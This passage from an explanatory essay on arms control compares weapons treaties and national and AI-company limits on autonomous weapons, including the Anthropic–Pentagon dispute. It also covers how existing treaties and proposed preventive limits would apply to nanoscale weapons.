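Fujimoto and Benz mention further obstacles. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but companies lead the development of AI, and AI may change considerably while diplomats are still negotiating. They suggest that it may be too early for formal limits and see value in confidence-building measures, such as telling other countries about military AI research. Such measures could reduce the risk of accidental war but would do little against a secret arsenal.

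### Lessons from earlier bans

Governments have banned several kinds of weapons, and the bans differ in what they cover and how anyone checks them.

| Treaty | What it bans | Routine inspections | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Development, production and possession | No | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Development, production, possession and use | Yes | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; Syria used the weapons after joining |
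| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Use and transfer | No | No army is known to have used them widely |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Production, possession, transfer and use | No | Members destroyed over 50 million mines; five European countries have recently left |
| Autonomous weapons text, September 2026 | Use that cannot comply with the laws of war | No | Not yet an agreement |

The biological weapons treaty is the most worrying precedent for mass-casualty risk. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons program. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It did so partly because it doubted that inspectors could detect cheating with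 equipment that also had peaceful uses, and that doubt applies even more strongly to drones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspections can work even when factories make related products for civilians. Its inspectors visit chemical plants and track certain ingredients, and they confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. But most of those weapons belonged to countries that no longer wanted them. Modern armies had often found gas less useful than explosives, whereas drones already cause most of the casualties in Ukraine.

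Campaigners' favorite precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, because governments agreed on it before the weapons had spread. The ban was also easy to accept, because it covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and let armies keep the ones they valued for measuring distances and guiding bombs. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might be similarly easy to accept if armies mainly wanted autonomy for attacking vehicles and other drones. There is little sign of this in Ukraine, where both sides use huge numbers of drones against individual soldiers.

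Campaigners secured the landmine ban outside the convention. When the convention's members could agree only on partial restrictions in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to write their own treaty, and a similar process led to a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. The convention has not produced a new ban or restriction on a weapon since 1996, although it added rules in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions. Human Rights Watch has argued for negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the convention too, and after the November decision Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere. Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa all warned in September against moving the talks or splitting them between forums.

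A separate treaty could begin with the roughly 100 countries that already want one, and no single country could veto it. It could also cover police use. But the countries that build the most military drones would probably stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with the landmine ban. That ban still influenced some of them, and the United States almost stopped using landmines for many years. Its influence weakened when countries felt threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced their withdrawal in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack, and the United States had by then agreed to supply mines to Ukraine.

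### National policies and AI companies

Without a treaty, limits depend on what each government and its suppliers decide. The US directive calls for appropriate human judgement, and many autonomous weapons need a senior review before the Pentagon develops or fields them, but the directive does not prohibit such weapons or require a person to approve each strike. President Donald Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released it by late September. A government can change such a policy without the agreement of other countries, so a rival has little reason to rely on it.

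China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. Among other things, the definition required that nobody could stop the weapon after launch. China abstained in the October vote, and a French researcher quoted in The Straits Times described its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The United States told the November conference that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. If the two countries agreed on a limit, it would cover far more of the world's military AI than a treaty among the 98 supporters.

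Some AI companies have set their own limits, and in 2026 one of these led to a public fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks and wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related measure.

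OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. Its published terms bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon is now rewriting that policy, and looser requirements for human control would weaken the protection. Earlier, in February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

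Anthropic's limit was also narrow, because it covered only fully autonomous weapons. The Washington Post reported that the US military used one of the company's chatbots to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. This use did not break the limit if people approved the strikes, but the number of targets raises the same doubt about human approval as Israel's Lavender.

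A company's refusal can delay a government, and the argument over it can alert the public. But a refusal cannot stop a determined government for long while other suppliers are willing to help and capable models can be downloaded for free. It also has little effect on the drones themselves, since a weapon like the one in Zaporizhzhia does not need a chatbot. Company limits would matter more for the systems that plan attacks and coordinate thousands of machines, which a ruler would need to replace officers.

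### What existing treaties cover at the nanoscale

No treaty deals specifically with nanoscale weapons, but the bans on biological and chemical weapons would cover some of them. The biological convention applies to microbes, other biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and its members have affirmed that this includes artificial ones. An engineered bacterium would therefore be illegal as a weapon, even if a laboratory had built it from scratch. A drone designed to spread a disease would also be illegal.

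The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any chemical used as a weapon that harms people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". A nanomachine that released a poison would fall under this ban, whether a person or an AI had designed the poison.

Freitas's replicator is harder to classify. It would be a rigid structure made mostly of carbon, with no biological parts, so lawyers could argue that it is not a biological agent. The chemical convention might cover it because it would take living tissue apart by chemical reactions, but a machine that damaged cells by cutting or blocking them might escape both treaties. If Richard Jones is right that any working replicator would have to resemble a living cell, the biological convention would probably apply.

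Neither treaty would restrict a nanofactory that made ordinary weapons, which Phoenix and Treder considered a more likely danger than grey goo. A million drones from such a factory would have the same legal status as drones made anywhere else. The biological convention's lack of inspections would also be a more serious weakness with nanomachines than with germs, since one hidden replicator could start an attack.

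### Proposals for preventive limits

Most of the proposals date from the years when grey goo was in the news. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, held a workshop in 1999 and published guidelines the following year. Their main rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could comply by making the machines depend on a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature, or on instructions sent from outside. The guidelines also discouraged designs that could evolve and called for ways to trace any replicating system to its maker.

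These rules guard well against accidents, and Drexler and Phoenix made them easy to follow by later arguing for factories instead of free-roaming machines. But the rules do nothing to stop someone who wants a weapon. The institute revised them in 2006, and they remained voluntary. In a 2003 law on nanotechnology, the US Congress requested a study of self-replicating nanomachines and possible guidelines for them. The resulting 2006 review by the National Academy of Sciences was inconclusive, and no binding rules on replicators followed.

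In 2002, Sean Howard, a writer on disarmament, proposed an "inner space" treaty to cover the world of atoms and molecules. He modeled it on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which governments agreed not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit before anyone had done so. He wanted governments to make a similar promise about nanotechnology weapons while these were still hypothetical. An inner space treaty would be harder to monitor, because governments could watch rocket launches with radar and telescopes, but work with atoms takes place inside ordinary laboratories, and much of it has medical or industrial uses. No government has opened negotiations on such a treaty.

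Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, offered the most detailed plan in a 2006 book on military nanotechnology. He suggested a limit for each use that would endanger arms control, the laws of war or civil society, rather than a ban on the whole field. He wanted to prohibit very small self-contained sensors and, with few exceptions, mobile robots smaller than a few tens of centimetres. He also proposed a ban on armed robots without human control, a ten-year moratorium on non-medical implants and other changes to soldiers' bodies, and inspections for the biological weapons treaty.

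An inspector can check the size limit by measuring a robot, whatever its software does, which makes the limit easier to verify than the Geneva text. It would have covered the palm-sized drones in *Slaughterbots*. Governments would have given up little by accepting it in 2006. But consumers now buy millions of small drones and armies depend on them, so the limit would now take away one of governments' main weapons.

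None of the limits Altmann proposed on small robots or sensors became law. His concern with armed robots had more effect. In 2009 he helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that called for talks on autonomous weapons four years before the convention took up the subject. The group later joined the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

Molecular manufacturing is still at the stage small drones had reached when he wrote. Few laboratories can place atoms as precisely as the one in Ottawa, so governments could register them and agree on what to report without much difficulty. A reporting rule would restrict very little, while stricter rules could hold back useful research or restrict the wrong machines. The reporting rule would also have to cover automated laboratories, where inspectors may find few scientists to interview.
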